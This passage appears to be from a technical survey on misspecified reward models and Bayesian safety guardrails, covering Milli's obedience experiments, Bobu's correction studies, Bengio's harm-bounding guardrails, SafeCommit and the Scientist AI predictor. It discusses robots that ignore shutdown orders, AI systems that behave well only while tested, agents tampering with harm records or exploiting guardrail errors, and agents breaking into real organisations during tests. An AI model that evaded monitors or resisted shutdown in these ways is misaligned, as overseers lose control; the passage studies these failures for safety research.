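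No hypothesis in the model gives an order for $a_2$ a probability above one in three, so after ten such orders in a row, even the best hypothesis gives the data a probability of only about 1 in 59,000. Something is clearly wrong with the model, but the posterior doesn't show it, as with the coin learner.

### Missing features and superfluous ones

To measure how much this matters on average, Milli and colleagues ran simulations with ten actions and ten features. They drew the weights once per run and new feature values for every action in every round, all from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The human was noisily rational with $\beta = 2$. The robot had no prior and estimated $\theta$ by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that made the orders so far most probable.

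With the right list of features, the robot earned more reward than an obedient one and eventually reached the largest possible advantage, while becoming less obedient. When the human was error-prone, the robot could gain a larger advantage in the long run, but it took longer to learn from the noisier orders.

The researchers then changed the number of features the robot could see. A robot with missing features obeyed less than it would have with the correct model, and its advantage could be negative, meaning it would have done better to obey blindly. A robot with superfluous features obeyed more than with the correct model. Its advantage was still positive and still reached the maximum, because its hypothesis class includes the true reward, with weights of zero on the features that don't matter.

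Missing features limit the reward a robot can earn, however many orders it sees. Because the features in these simulations are independent, one can calculate the limit as about 95% of the maximum reward for a robot that sees nine of the ten features, and about 70% for one that sees five. Following a perfectly rational human's orders earns 100%, so either robot should obey such a person. Both could still help a sufficiently careless human.

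Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should risk including too many features rather than too few. Taken to the extreme, this advice leads to universal priors, which include every computable hypothesis.

### Misjudging how error-prone the human is

The robot also needs a value for $\beta$, but a wrong value makes no difference to the maximum-likelihood robot. The probability of an order depends only on the ratio $\theta/\beta$, so a robot that assumes twice the true $\beta$ estimates weights twice as large. Doubling every weight leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged, so the robot behaves as it would have with the correct value.

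A Bayesian robot has a prior over the size of the weights, so it can't rescale them freely. Suppose it assigns a 90% probability to a person preferring tea to coffee by 1 unit of reward, and 10% to their preferring coffee by 1. The person then orders coffee, which multiplies the odds that they prefer coffee by $e^{1/\beta}$. If the robot assumes $\beta = 0.2$, this factor is 148, the odds become about 16 to 1 for coffee, and it brings coffee. If it assumes $\beta = 2$, the factor is only 1.65, the odds are still more than 5 to 1 for tea, and it brings tea. Milli and colleagues take this sensitivity to $\beta$ as a reason to prefer the maximum-likelihood robot, even though the Bayesian one is optimal when its model is correct.

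*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the result about $\beta$ to decisions with many steps, showing that a learner that assumes the wrong noise level still correctly ranks all possible ways of behaving. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a learner that assumes the wrong discount rate may rank them incorrectly, and that very mild errors in the model of human behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

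The kind of mistake people make matters too. In experiments in *Human irrationality* (2021), a learner that always assumed random noise did much worse than one with a correct model of the simulated human's irrationality. One simulated human planned only a few steps ahead, so it walked to a nearby reward without considering a distant one. The learner that assumed random noise inferred that the nearby reward could not be much smaller than the distant one.

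### Ten rounds of obedience

Maximum likelihood also gives the robot a way to notice missing features. If some weights make the ordered action best, then after a single order the robot can make that order almost certain by choosing very large weights in the right direction. Milli and colleagues prove that it therefore follows its first order whenever at least one robot that acts on an estimate of $\theta$ would. The proof sets a generous cap on the size of the weights, because the likelihood would otherwise have no maximum. A Bayesian robot might refuse its first order, because its prior can outweigh one order.

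In their detection method, the robot obeys for the first ten rounds. It estimates $\theta$ from each order separately and checks whether the ordered action is the best one under that estimate. With the right features, nearly every order should pass. If the share that passes is noticeably below 1, the robot infers that its model is wrong and keeps obeying. Otherwise, it starts using its own judgement. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and eventually did just as well when none were missing.

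The test is much better at detecting many missing features than a few. A robot that knows only one feature can explain orders for just two of the ten actions, those with the highest and lowest values of that feature. But with nine features, any of ten randomly drawn actions is the best one for some weights, just as each corner of a triangle is the farthest point in some direction. A robot that lacks one feature out of ten will therefore pass every time, no matter how much the human cares about the missing feature.

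Carey found a different way the test can fail. In each round, the human can order a better action $a^+$ or a worse one $a^-$, and always orders $a^+$. Because of a programming error, the robot treats the two as a single action $a$, and whenever it decides to do $a$, it does $a^-$. The robot registers ten orders for $a$, which its model predicts perfectly, so it passes the test and keeps doing $a^-$ forever. If $a^+$ were shutting down, the robot would permanently ignore shutdown orders.

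Adding reward features would not help here, because the error is in the robot's description of its own actions. Even deciding to keep obeying would be useless if the robot still used that description to interpret orders.

### Corrections that do not make sense

People can also correct a robot physically. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), a robot arm carries a cup, and a person pushes the arm away because they want it farther from their body. The robot has no feature for distance from people. The push happens to lower the arm slightly, so the robot learns to carry cups closer to the table.

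The researchers' remedy is to ask how efficient the push was. The robot compares the actual push $u$ with the weakest push $u^*$ that would have changed the features it knows about by the same amount, and calculates

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

where $k$ is 7 for an arm with seven joints. A high $\hat\beta$ here means a more rational human, the opposite of the convention in Milli's paper. A push of strength 5 scores about 3.5 if the weakest sufficient push had strength 4.9, but only 0.15 if a push of strength 1 would have been enough. A low score suggests that the person was trying to change something else. The robot converts the score into a probability that the correction concerned a feature it knows, and learns less from the push when that probability is low.

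Bobu and colleagues first collected one push from each of 12 people. The scores were significantly higher when the robot knew the feature the person was correcting. In a second study, another 12 people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the new method kept it significantly closer to the desired path than a method that learned fully from every push (p = 0.001). The two methods did not differ significantly when the robot had the feature. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method.

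To convert scores into probabilities, the researchers needed examples of pushes where they already knew whether the feature was missing. Using the method on a robot in someone's home means assuming that the robot's unknown features would produce similar scores. The method also only limits the damage, since the robot still doesn't learn to keep its distance.

The two designs respond in nearly opposite ways when a correction fits their models poorly. Milli's robot obeys because of the poor fit, whereas the arm declines to learn from the correction. Not learning is reasonable for an arm that people can simply push again, but it would be a bad response to a shutdown order. Carey's faulty robot also dismissed such orders as noise.

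In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to full demonstrations. Twelve people guided the arm from a shelf to a table while keeping the cup away from their bodies. The robot's hypotheses covered only efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. As hoped, its posterior was spread over all the hypotheses, with low confidence in each.

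The researchers then had people start from a different position, where some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. From one such demonstration, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other people took a short path that ignored the laptop. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence, but it still favored the inference that people wanted to protect the laptop.

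A robot may explain a person's behaviour fairly well with the features it has even though the person wants something else. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation and expect it to be worse in richer hypothesis classes, where it takes much more human input before every hypothesis fails. This complicates the advice to add features, because a larger class is more likely to contain the truth, but if it doesn't, the robot is less likely to detect the problem.

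### Teaching the robot what it lacks

Later work tries to add the missing feature once the robot has detected that something is missing. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks for a lesson when its confidence is low. To teach it about the laptop, a person places the robot's arm above the laptop and moves it away, repeating this in several directions. A neural network learns the new feature from these movements. The robot then returns to the correction it couldn't explain and uses it to update the weights it gives its features.

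Twelve people with technical backgrounds taught features to a simulated arm, using ten movements for each feature. The features they taught were much closer to the intended ones than randomly initialised networks were. Rewards built on these features were also more accurate than those from a neural network trained on expert demonstrations. But the researchers had told the participants which features to teach, and they acknowledge that people may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort. The robot also asks for a lesson only when its confidence is low, so it would not have asked for one after the demonstrations it attributed to the laptop.

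Some methods that sound similar solve a different problem, because they work only with features already on the robot's list. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot looks for features that vary widely from one demonstration to the next, which may mean the person wasn't paying attention to them. It then names the feature and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with 12 people, this improved the learned reward slightly, while requests that didn't name the feature made it slightly worse. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to choose questions about people's preferences.

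Language models can suggest features missing from a robot's list. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that takes typed feedback such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model checks whether the existing features account for the feedback. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes the code to compute it. It can also broaden "laptop" to "electronics" and remove features that seem irrelevant. In seven simulated navigation scenarios, FLEX achieved average scores between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is optimal. A system that could only add features scored as low as 0.59. In a study with 12 people, participants rated FLEX significantly higher than two alternatives at understanding what they meant.

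The competing systems got worse over longer series of corrections, partly because they accumulated spurious features. Superfluous features did no lasting harm in Milli's simulations, but the robot in those simulations could learn from as many orders as it needed. Robots that learn from a few demonstrations may never find out which features to ignore. Removing features is also risky, because the robot may lose one that humans care about. FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, which FLEX's developers say breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences.

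In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) let the whole hypothesis class change during a conversation. A shopper may ask for cake ingredients and later mention that the cake must be dairy-free. After each exchange, a language model proposes new sets of goals and discards unlikely ones. In one version, it also compares the remaining sets in pairs, and the system scores each set by its share of wins. Ma and colleagues don't claim that this method is optimal or that it converges. The theorem that a robot can't expect to do worse than it would by obeying doesn't cover the method, because these scores are not a Bayesian posterior and a goal that the language model never proposes gets no score.

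## A guardrail that bounds the probability of harm

The robots in the last two sections chose their own actions, so mistakes in their reward models led directly to mistakes in their actions. In the 2024 paper that supplied the background section's result on independent data, Bengio and colleagues instead have one system propose actions and a guardrail with its own Bayesian learner check each proposal. The guardrail blocks an action if its probability of harm is too high under any sufficiently plausible theory of the world.

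The check runs each time the system proposes an action. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a blog post about the paper, Bengio argues that testing a system before release is useful but not sufficient. Testers can try only some of the cases the system will meet, and the system may recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

Developers need a source of data that carries information about harm, but they don't have to write down a safety rule for the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues leave the construction of that source to future work. Any ambiguity in what people mean by "harm" becomes uncertainty about which theory is correct, so the theories must also include the right interpretation.

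The paper describes a committee of wise people who each have a different theory of the world. All the theories fit the available data and one is correct, but nobody knows which. If the members vote on whether an action is dangerous, the majority may outvote the one who is right. If the committee instead adopts the highest probability of harm that any member gives, the true probability can't exceed it, because the correct member's estimate was among those considered. With enough members, though, someone will object to almost anything. The guardrail therefore ignores theories whose posterior is too low, but it is difficult to do this without also ignoring the true one.

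### The bound for independent data

The simpler of the paper's two bounds applies when the data are independent draws from the true distribution. The hypothesis class is a finite or countable list of theories, no two of which predict the same distribution of data. For a proposed action, let $h(\tau)$ be the probability of harm under theory $\tau$, and let $D$ be the data so far. The guardrail finds the theory $\tilde\tau$ with the largest product $P(\tau \mid D)\,h(\tau)$, which will be one that is both fairly plausible and fairly alarming. If the true theory $\tau^*$ has positive prior probability, then once there are enough data,

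$$h(\tau^*) \leq h(\tilde\tau)$$

The guardrail can then allow an action whenever $h(\tilde\tau)$ is below its threshold. To prove the bound, Bengio and colleagues start from the fact that the posterior of the truth converges to 1, so from some point on the truth is the most probable theory. After that point,

$$P(\tau^* \mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\geq\; P(\tilde\tau \mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\geq\; P(\tau^* \mid D)\,h(\tau^*)$$

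The first inequality holds because no theory has a higher posterior than the truth, and the second because $\tilde\tau$ has the largest product. Dividing both ends by $P(\tau^* \mid D)$ gives the bound.

This argument needs the grain of truth twice. Convergence comes from a 1949 theorem by Doob, which covers every theory that could be true except for a set with prior probability zero. Only a positive prior guarantees that the true theory is outside that set. The division at the end also requires the true theory's posterior to be above zero.

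The theorem does not specify how much data is enough. Suppose the true hypothesis has a posterior of 2% and puts the probability of harm at 60%, while a rival has a posterior of 98% and puts it at 3%. The products of posterior and harm probability are 0.012 and 0.0294, so the guardrail picks the rival and reports 3%.

The requirement that no two theories predict the same data also excludes theories that a guardrail needs to handle. In the background section, a coin learner had to judge an untried button. Two theories that agree about every toss and disagree only about the button predict the same data, so the bound excludes them by assumption.

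### Why the truth rarely loses much weight

A system that acts affects what it observes next, so its data are not independent. The posterior probability of the true theory may then never approach 1, but Bengio and colleagues show that it is unlikely to fall very far. Their argument holds even when several theories predict the same data. They take it from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in which a learner imitates a demonstrator and asks for help when its models of the demonstrator disagree.

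Let $w_t$ be the posterior of the truth after $t$ observations, $P^*(z)$ the probability that the truth gives to the next observation $z$, and $Q(z)$ the learner's own prediction, averaged over all its theories. By Bayes' rule, $w_{t+1} = w_t\,P^*(z)/Q(z)$. The proof follows the inverse of the posterior, $W_t = 1/w_t$, which grows when the truth loses weight:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t\,\frac{Q(z)}{P^*(z)}$$

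Since $z$ really comes from the true distribution, the expected value of $W_{t+1}$ weights each $z$ by $P^*(z)$:

$$E[W_{t+1}] = \sum_{z:\,P^*(z)>0} P^*(z)\,W_t\,\frac{Q(z)}{P^*(z)} = W_t \sum_{z:\,P^*(z)>0} Q(z) \;\leq\; W_t$$

The factor $P^*(z)$ cancels, and the remaining probabilities add up to at most 1, so $W_t$ never rises in expectation. This makes it a supermartingale.

A coin that lands heads 60% of the time illustrates the cancellation. The learner assigns probability 1/2 to the true chance of heads, 60%, and 1/2 to an alternative, 80%, so $W$ starts at 2. Heads lowers the posterior of the truth to 3/7 and raises $W$ to 7/3. Tails raises the posterior to 2/3 and lowers $W$ to 3/2. The average of $W$ after one flip is 0.6 × 7/3 + 0.4 × 3/2 = 2, its starting value.

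Bengio and colleagues compare $W$ to the price of a stock on which nobody can expect to make money. Suppose an investor buys at the initial price and plans to sell if the price ever rises by a factor of $1/\delta$. If that happened with a probability above $\delta$, the investor would make a profit on average, which a supermartingale rules out. This is Ville's inequality, from 1939. The initial price is $1/P(\tau^*)$, so the result for the posterior is

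$$\Pr\big(w_t < \delta\,P(\tau^*) \text{ at some time } t\big) \;\leq\; \delta$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior probability of the true hypothesis never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. If the prior is 0.01 and $\delta$ is 0.05, the posterior has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 0.0005.

### From the posterior to a bound on harm

The guardrail chooses which theories to check by ranking them by posterior. It checks a theory if its posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. With $\alpha = 1$ it checks only the top theory, and a smaller $\alpha$ lets it check more. The combined posterior can't exceed 1, so the checked set includes every theory with a posterior of at least $\alpha$.

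If $\alpha < \delta\,P(\tau^*)$, the truth therefore stays in the checked set at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$. Whenever it is in the set,

$$h(\tau^*) \;\leq\; \max_{\tau \text{ in the checked set}} h(\tau)$$

The chance of failure $\delta$ covers the guardrail's whole lifetime and every action that anyone might propose. The bound holds from the start, whereas with independent data it holds only after a waiting period.

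The proof depends on a positive $P(\tau^*)$ at each of these steps:

- **Starting the supermartingale.** $W$ starts at $1/P(\tau^*)$. With a prior of zero it is infinite from the start and stays infinite, so Ville's inequality has nothing to work with.
- **Choosing $\alpha$.** The condition $\alpha < \delta\,P(\tau^*)$ has no positive solution if $P(\tau^*)$ is zero.
- **Taking the maximum.** The highest estimate in the set is sure to be at least as high as the true one only if the true theory is in the set.

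Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that does not require a checked set. This bound is the largest product of posterior and harm probability, as in the independent case, divided by $\delta\,P(\tau^*)$. With the figures above, a theory with a posterior of one half and a harm probability of 3% gives 0.5 × 0.03 / 0.0005 = 30, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

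### A theory the guardrail does not have

Suppose a guardrail blocks actions with an estimated harm probability above 5%. Two theories put the probability of harm from some action at 1% and 3%. The true theory puts it at 60%, and all three fit the data equally well. The table compares a guardrail that considers only the first two theories with one that also gives the true theory a prior of 0.01. In both cases, the first two theories share the remaining probability equally.

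| How the guardrail estimates harm | True theory missing | True theory has prior 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the posterior | 2% | 2.6% |
| Theory with the largest product | 3% | 3% |
| Checked set, $\alpha = 0.02$ | 3% | 3% |
| Checked set, $\alpha = 0.0004$ | 3% | 60% |

If the true theory is missing, every version allows the action, and lowering $\alpha$ further would not help. If the true theory has a prior of 0.01, only the checked set with the small $\alpha$ blocks the action. The average hardly changes because the theory contributes only 1% of 60%, or 0.6 percentage points.

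In this history, any $\alpha$ up to 0.01 would have worked, because the posterior of the truth never moved. But the designer must choose $\alpha$ before seeing the data. To keep the risk of losing the truth to 5%, the theorem requires an $\alpha$ below 0.0005.

An example in the paper's appendix shows that this isn't just a cautious estimate. Suppose there are only two theories, and the true one has a prior of 0.01. A particular first observation has a probability of 5% under the true theory and 100% under its rival, and the two theories agree about everything afterwards. If that observation occurs, the true theory's posterior drops to about 0.000505 and stays there, so an $\alpha$ of 0.0006 would exclude it permanently.

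The designer doesn't know $P(\tau^*)$, because that would require knowing which theory is true. Suppose the designer sets $\alpha$ to 0.0004, believing that the prior is about 0.01, when it is actually one in a million. The theorem's limit on the probability of failure, $\alpha/P(\tau^*)$, is then 400, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. A 5% limit would require an $\alpha$ below 0.00000005. Nobody can tell from the data which of the two values the prior has. Even a prior that covers every computable theory gives the true theory a positive weight of unknown size.

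Cohen and colleagues faced the same problem with their imitator. They recommend setting $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below the prior on the truth, but concede that someone has to estimate that prior and say they have no general guidance on how. They also call realizability infeasible in many contexts. They suggest, among other things, collecting data first and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. This can greatly raise the weight of the truth when many wrong theories soon make bad predictions, but it doesn't help in the example above, because all the theories fit equally well.

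One drawback of a tiny $\alpha$ is that it leaves more theories to check, any of which can block an action. If the leading theory has a posterior of one half, an $\alpha$ of 0.0005 can admit nearly 1,400 theories, and an $\alpha$ of 0.00000005 nearly 14 million. Bengio and colleagues note that some simple theories may fit even an arbitrarily large dataset and still classify harmless actions as harmful. They leave open how much such theories would hamper the agent, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

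### Falling back on the nearest theories

The paper briefly considers the case where the true theory is not among the candidates. With independent data, the posterior then concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in KL divergence, as in Berk's theorem. Bengio and colleagues propose adapting their convergence result by replacing the true theory with these closest theories.

That substitution works for convergence, but it does not preserve the bound on harm. If a single theory $\hat\tau$ is nearest and replaces $\tau^*$ throughout the earlier proof, the conclusion becomes $h(\hat\tau) \leq h(\tilde\tau)$. The guardrail's estimate is then at least as high as the probability of harm under the best-fitting wrong theory, but that probability may be 1% when the true one is 60%.

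Such a gap is possible because, as the background section explained, errors about rare or untried harms hardly count in KL divergence.

Some other theory in the class, wrong but pessimistic, may block the action for a while instead. Suppose theory A assigns harm a probability of 3% and theory C assigns it 50%. Both are wrong, and C's divergence is larger by 0.01. They start with equal priors, and $\alpha$ is 0.0005. At first the guardrail blocks the action because of C. After about 760 typical observations, C's posterior falls below 0.0005, so the guardrail stops checking C and allows the action. Those observations may all be unrelated to the action.

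If two wrong theories are equally near the truth, the posterior keeps switching between them, so the guardrail may alternate between blocking and allowing the same action. The paper's appendix gives the example of a fair coin and a learner that considers only two opposite biases. Let the biases be 70% and 30% heads, and suppose the 70% theory also correctly predicts that an action is harmful, while the 30% theory predicts that it is safe. With $\alpha$ at 0.0005, the guardrail stops checking the 70% theory whenever tails are ahead by nine or more. After 100 tosses, tails are that far ahead in about 18% of runs.

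### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated bandit, a slot machine with ten arms. An agent pulls an arm up to 25 times per episode. It observes which of ten features each arm has but isn't told which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward equals the number of those features it has, and individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1.

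If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the average reward that the best arm offers in a typical game, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. The researchers wanted to imitate situations where something the user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

There are 1,024 possible combinations of rewarded features. The agent starts with equal probabilities for all of them, updates after each reward, and tends to choose arms with a high expected reward. Four guardrails are applied to it in turn. Each blocks an arm if its estimate of the probability of an explosion exceeds a limit, and the episode ends if it blocks every arm. The first bases its estimate on the theory with the largest product, the second on the checked set, and the third on the average over the posterior. The fourth is given the true probability,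 which the others have to estimate.

The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for a range of limits:

- The cheating guardrail had almost no explosions when the limit was low enough. With a limit of 10% it had many, since a 10% risk at each of 25 steps adds up to a 93% chance of an explosion.
- The guardrail that used the average had no explosions at low limits and many at higher ones, and it generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.
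- The checked set with an $\alpha$ near 0 blocked almost everything, so both explosions and rewards were rare. With an $\alpha$ near 1 it blocked little. The agent earned more and exploded more often, until explosions came so early that they reduced the earnings as well.
- With a middling $\alpha$, the checked set did about as well as the average, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse.
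- The largest-product rule was about as cautious as the checked set with a low $\alpha$, although the data were not independent and some combinations of paying features predicted identical data.

The required $\alpha$ can be calculated in this experiment because the prior on the truth is known to be 1/1,024. To keep the probability of losing the truth to 5%, $\alpha$ must be below about 0.00005. The theorem gives no guarantee for any $\alpha$ above 1/1,024.

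A separate set of 10,000 episodes, with no blocking and no explosions, tested how often the checked set's estimate was at least as high as the true explosion probability. For larger values of $\alpha$, this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly on arms that were not very dangerous. For arms with a true explosion probability of 50%, a large $\alpha$ usually produced an estimate that was too low, so a guardrail with a good average record can still fail on the actions for which people need it.

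The experiment measures how tight the bound is and how much using it reduces reward. It does not test misspecification, because the prior includes the true combination in every episode, with its actual probability.

### Removing the true world on purpose

In *SafeCommit*, Akewar and Ranjan (August 2026) do test a safety filter whose hypotheses leave out the truth, though the filter isn't Bayesian. It is for AI agents that rely on stored memories when they take actions with side effects. For example, an agent may remember that a folder holds only temporary files, although someone has since started using it for shared results. The filter lists possible worlds, such as one where the folder is still temporary and one where it is shared. It allows the agent to delete the folder only if deletion is safe in every world that remains plausible. Otherwise it runs a simple check, such as looking up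 who owns the folder. If no check is likely to settle the matter, it defers, asks for approval or abstains.

The filter uses no prior. It scores each world by how badly it fits the evidence and discards those with scores above a cut-off. Akewar and Ranjan set the cut-off using past cases with known answers, a method called conformal prediction, so that the filter keeps the true world at least 95% of the time if it is on the list. An unsafe action can occur only if the true world is missing from the final set, so its probability is at most 5%. If the true world has a probability $\beta$ of not being on the list, the limit rises to 5% plus $\beta$. Both limits hold only if new cases resemble the past ones.

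In the main simulation, the true world was always on the list. An agent that acted on the best-fitting world took an unsafe action in 41.2% of episodes, and the filter reduced this to 2.6%. Akewar and Ranjan then randomly removed the true world from the list at four rates. They ran each test ten times, with 4,000 episodes per run.

| True world missing from the list | Unsafe actions | Limit (5% + $\beta$) | Filter declined to act |
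|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 2.0% | 3.9% | 7.0% | 0% |
| 5.0% | 6.2% | 10.0% | 0% |
| 10.1% | 10.1% | 15.1% | 0% |

If episodes with a complete list kept their 2.6% rate, about three quarters of the episodes missing the true world ended in an unsafe action. More worryingly, the filter never declined to act (last column), although it always could, because its checks only distinguish between worlds on the list. Without the true world, the remaining worlds could all point to the same wrong action. Akewar and Ranjan conclude that designers must separately measure how often their systems fail to list the true world and how well the cut-off is calibrated.

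The exact figures depend on a simple simulation with three to six worlds per episode, handwritten safety rules, checks that always gave the right answer, and worlds omitted at random. A real system would probably miss strange worlds more often than ordinary ones, which could be better or worse than random omission, depending on how dangerous the strange worlds are. But the experiment shows that a filter can fail in this way without using Bayes' rule.

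### Harm and recorded harm

Including the right theory in the prior may still not be enough, because the guardrail learns about harm only through records of it. Bengio and colleagues compare two theories that make the same predictions about everything except the harm variable. Under $\tau^*$, this variable is 1 when harm has occurred, while under $\tau^\dagger$ it is 1 when the sensors, or whatever else records harm, register it.

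As long as the recording works, both theories fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. Careful labelling can't change that, because a correct label fits both theories. If the designers want the guardrail to bound the probability of real harm, they have to include $\tau^*$ in the prior.

If the recording fails, the data favour the wrong theory. Suppose $\tau^*$ has a posterior of 0.01 when some harm goes unrecorded. If $\tau^*$ assigned the false record a probability of 0.001 and every other theory assigned it a probability close to 1, the posterior of $\tau^*$ falls to about 0.00001. With an $\alpha$ of 0.0004, the guardrail no longer checks $\tau^*$.

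This is consistent with the theorem that the truth rarely loses much weight. The theorem applies to whichever theory generates the data. The data are records, and once the recording has failed, $\tau^\dagger$ is the theory that generates them.

The system that proposes actions may have a reason to cause such a failure, since the guardrail would then stop blocking profitable but harmful actions. Bengio and colleagues suggest treating tampering as a harm in its own right. Both theories stay in the checked set until the first failure, with a probability that approaches 1 as $\alpha$ shrinks. If $\tau^*$ counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt. But if one attempt succeeds, the checked set may no longer contain the theory that would have led the guardrail to block the next one.

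### More computation and the same prior

All these bounds assume that the guardrail can calculate exact posteriors, which is easy with 1,024 theories and impossible with theories of the whole world. In an online forum post, a co-author of the paper by Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that obtaining such a Bayesian oracle is the hard part. The post describes the goal as a safety case that involves proofs, which is weaker than a formal proof of safety.

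The paper proposes training neural networks to approximate the posterior. It warns that the checked set is much harder to approximate than the posterior, and that a network will make errors. An agent whose proposals must pass the guardrail might learn to find and exploit those errors.

Bengio sees an advantage in this approach because more computing power can bring the estimates closer to the exact posterior, even without more data. If so, the guardrail would improve as AI systems become more powerful. But the 2% in the first row of the earlier table is already an exact posterior average. As long as the 60% theory is missing from the prior, more computation would only bring the estimate closer to 2%. The blog post addresses this by requiring a "sufficiently broad" prior.

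Solving one of the paper's open problems could relax that condition. A complete theory of the world is too large to search for or calculate with, so Bengio and colleagues would like to derive bounds from partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong before a risky decision. The prior might then not have to include a single model that is right about everything. A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), instead defines safety relative to the posterior and acknowledges that misspecification can make that posterior wrong.

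## The Scientist AI predictor, judged against its own posterior

The guardrail bounds of 2024 limit the probability of harm under the true theory of the world, so they fail if the prior leaves that theory out. In 2026, a team led by Yoshua Bengio at the AI safety nonprofit LawZero published a safety theorem that holds whether or not the prior includes that theory, because the team measures danger with the learner's own posterior.

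In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero also warns that systems may acquire unintended goals when they learn by imitating people and then by winning their approval. The team argues that a system trained only to predict, which it calls Scientist AI, is very unlikely to develop such a hidden agenda.

### A system that only predicts

The Predictor, the central component of the design, is a neural network that takes a question and a possible answer and returns a probability. It keeps no memory between questions. It assigns probabilities to statements in natural language, mathematics or code, each of which must be either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030".

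The hypotheses are causal models, written as programs that specify, for every statement, which other statements affect its truth and how. The prior $P_0$ gives every program a positive probability, and the team suggests giving shorter ones more. Conditioning on a dataset of $n$ records produces the posterior $P_n$, which the Predictor learns to approximate. The true distribution is $P^*$.

Most of the records concern what somebody said. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company stating that its product is safe. The dataset records only that the company said this. Whether the product is safe is a separate question with its own probability.

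Recording a statement as something someone wrote, rather than as fact, can stop a learner from ruling out the truth by accident. Lu and Bengio describe security tests in which AI agents broke into three real organisations. The testers had told the agents they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines online. A predictor that accepted the instructions as fact would have given a real break-in a probability of zero, while one that recorded them as something the testers wrote could still have considered that the testers were wrong.

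Training does not reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. The Predictor can estimate whether publishing a forecast would cause a bank run, but it gets no reward if the forecast comes true by causing one.

The software around the Predictor includes a guardrail against a harmful event $H$ that the designers specify. Before releasing an answer, the software queries the Predictor for the probability of $H$ with and without the release. It withholds the answer if the release would raise the estimated log-odds of $H$ by at least a threshold $\alpha$. Each estimate averages over the whole posterior, whereas the stricter of the 2024 guardrails used the highest estimate from a set of plausible theories.

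### The theorem and its two factors

To define a dangerous predictor, the team compares using a predictor $Q$ behind its guardrail with never releasing any answers. The residual risk is the resulting rise in the log-odds of $H$ over the whole period of use, or zero if there is no rise:

$$a_H(Q) = \max\big(0,\; \operatorname{logit} P_n(H \mid Q \text{ with guardrail}) - \operatorname{logit} P_n(H \mid \text{no answers})\big)$$

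$Q$ is dangerous if $a_H(Q)$ exceeds a limit $A_{\text{safe}}$ that the designers choose. Both probabilities in the formula come from $P_n$, and $P^*$ does not appear. The theorem is that at every step of training,

$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \;\leq\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Both factors refer to the training loss, which measures how much $Q$ disagrees with $P_n$ and is zero only if they agree on every question. The team divides all possible predictors into narrow bands of nearly equal loss.

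- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the network starts from random settings, before any training.
- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction in any band, at any step.

The bound holds because the probability of a dangerous predictor is an average of the dangerous fractions in the bands, weighted by how likely training is to be in each band. No fraction exceeds $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$, so the average doesn't either. For example, if at most one in a billion predictors in each band is dangerous at the start, and training raises that fraction no more than a thousandfold, the probability is at most one in a million.

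The proof assumes only that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is finite and that training never reaches predictors that the random start had no chance of producing. These conditions alone guarantee little. If training turned a one-in-a-billion fraction into a certainty, $C_{\text{bad}}$ would be a billion and the bound would be 1. The theorem is useful only if the product is small. The team argues informally that it is, but acknowledges that nobody can calculate either factor directly in practice.

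### Why scattered errors should be harmless

The argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that large-scale deliberate harm takes many coordinated errors. Suppose the guardrail supervises a mental-health chatbot, and the harm requires 100 damaging replies to each of 100 users. The Predictor would have to rate all 10,000 replies as safe. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is $10^{-20{,}000}$. This figure is meant only to give a sense of scale, because the theorem does not assume independence.

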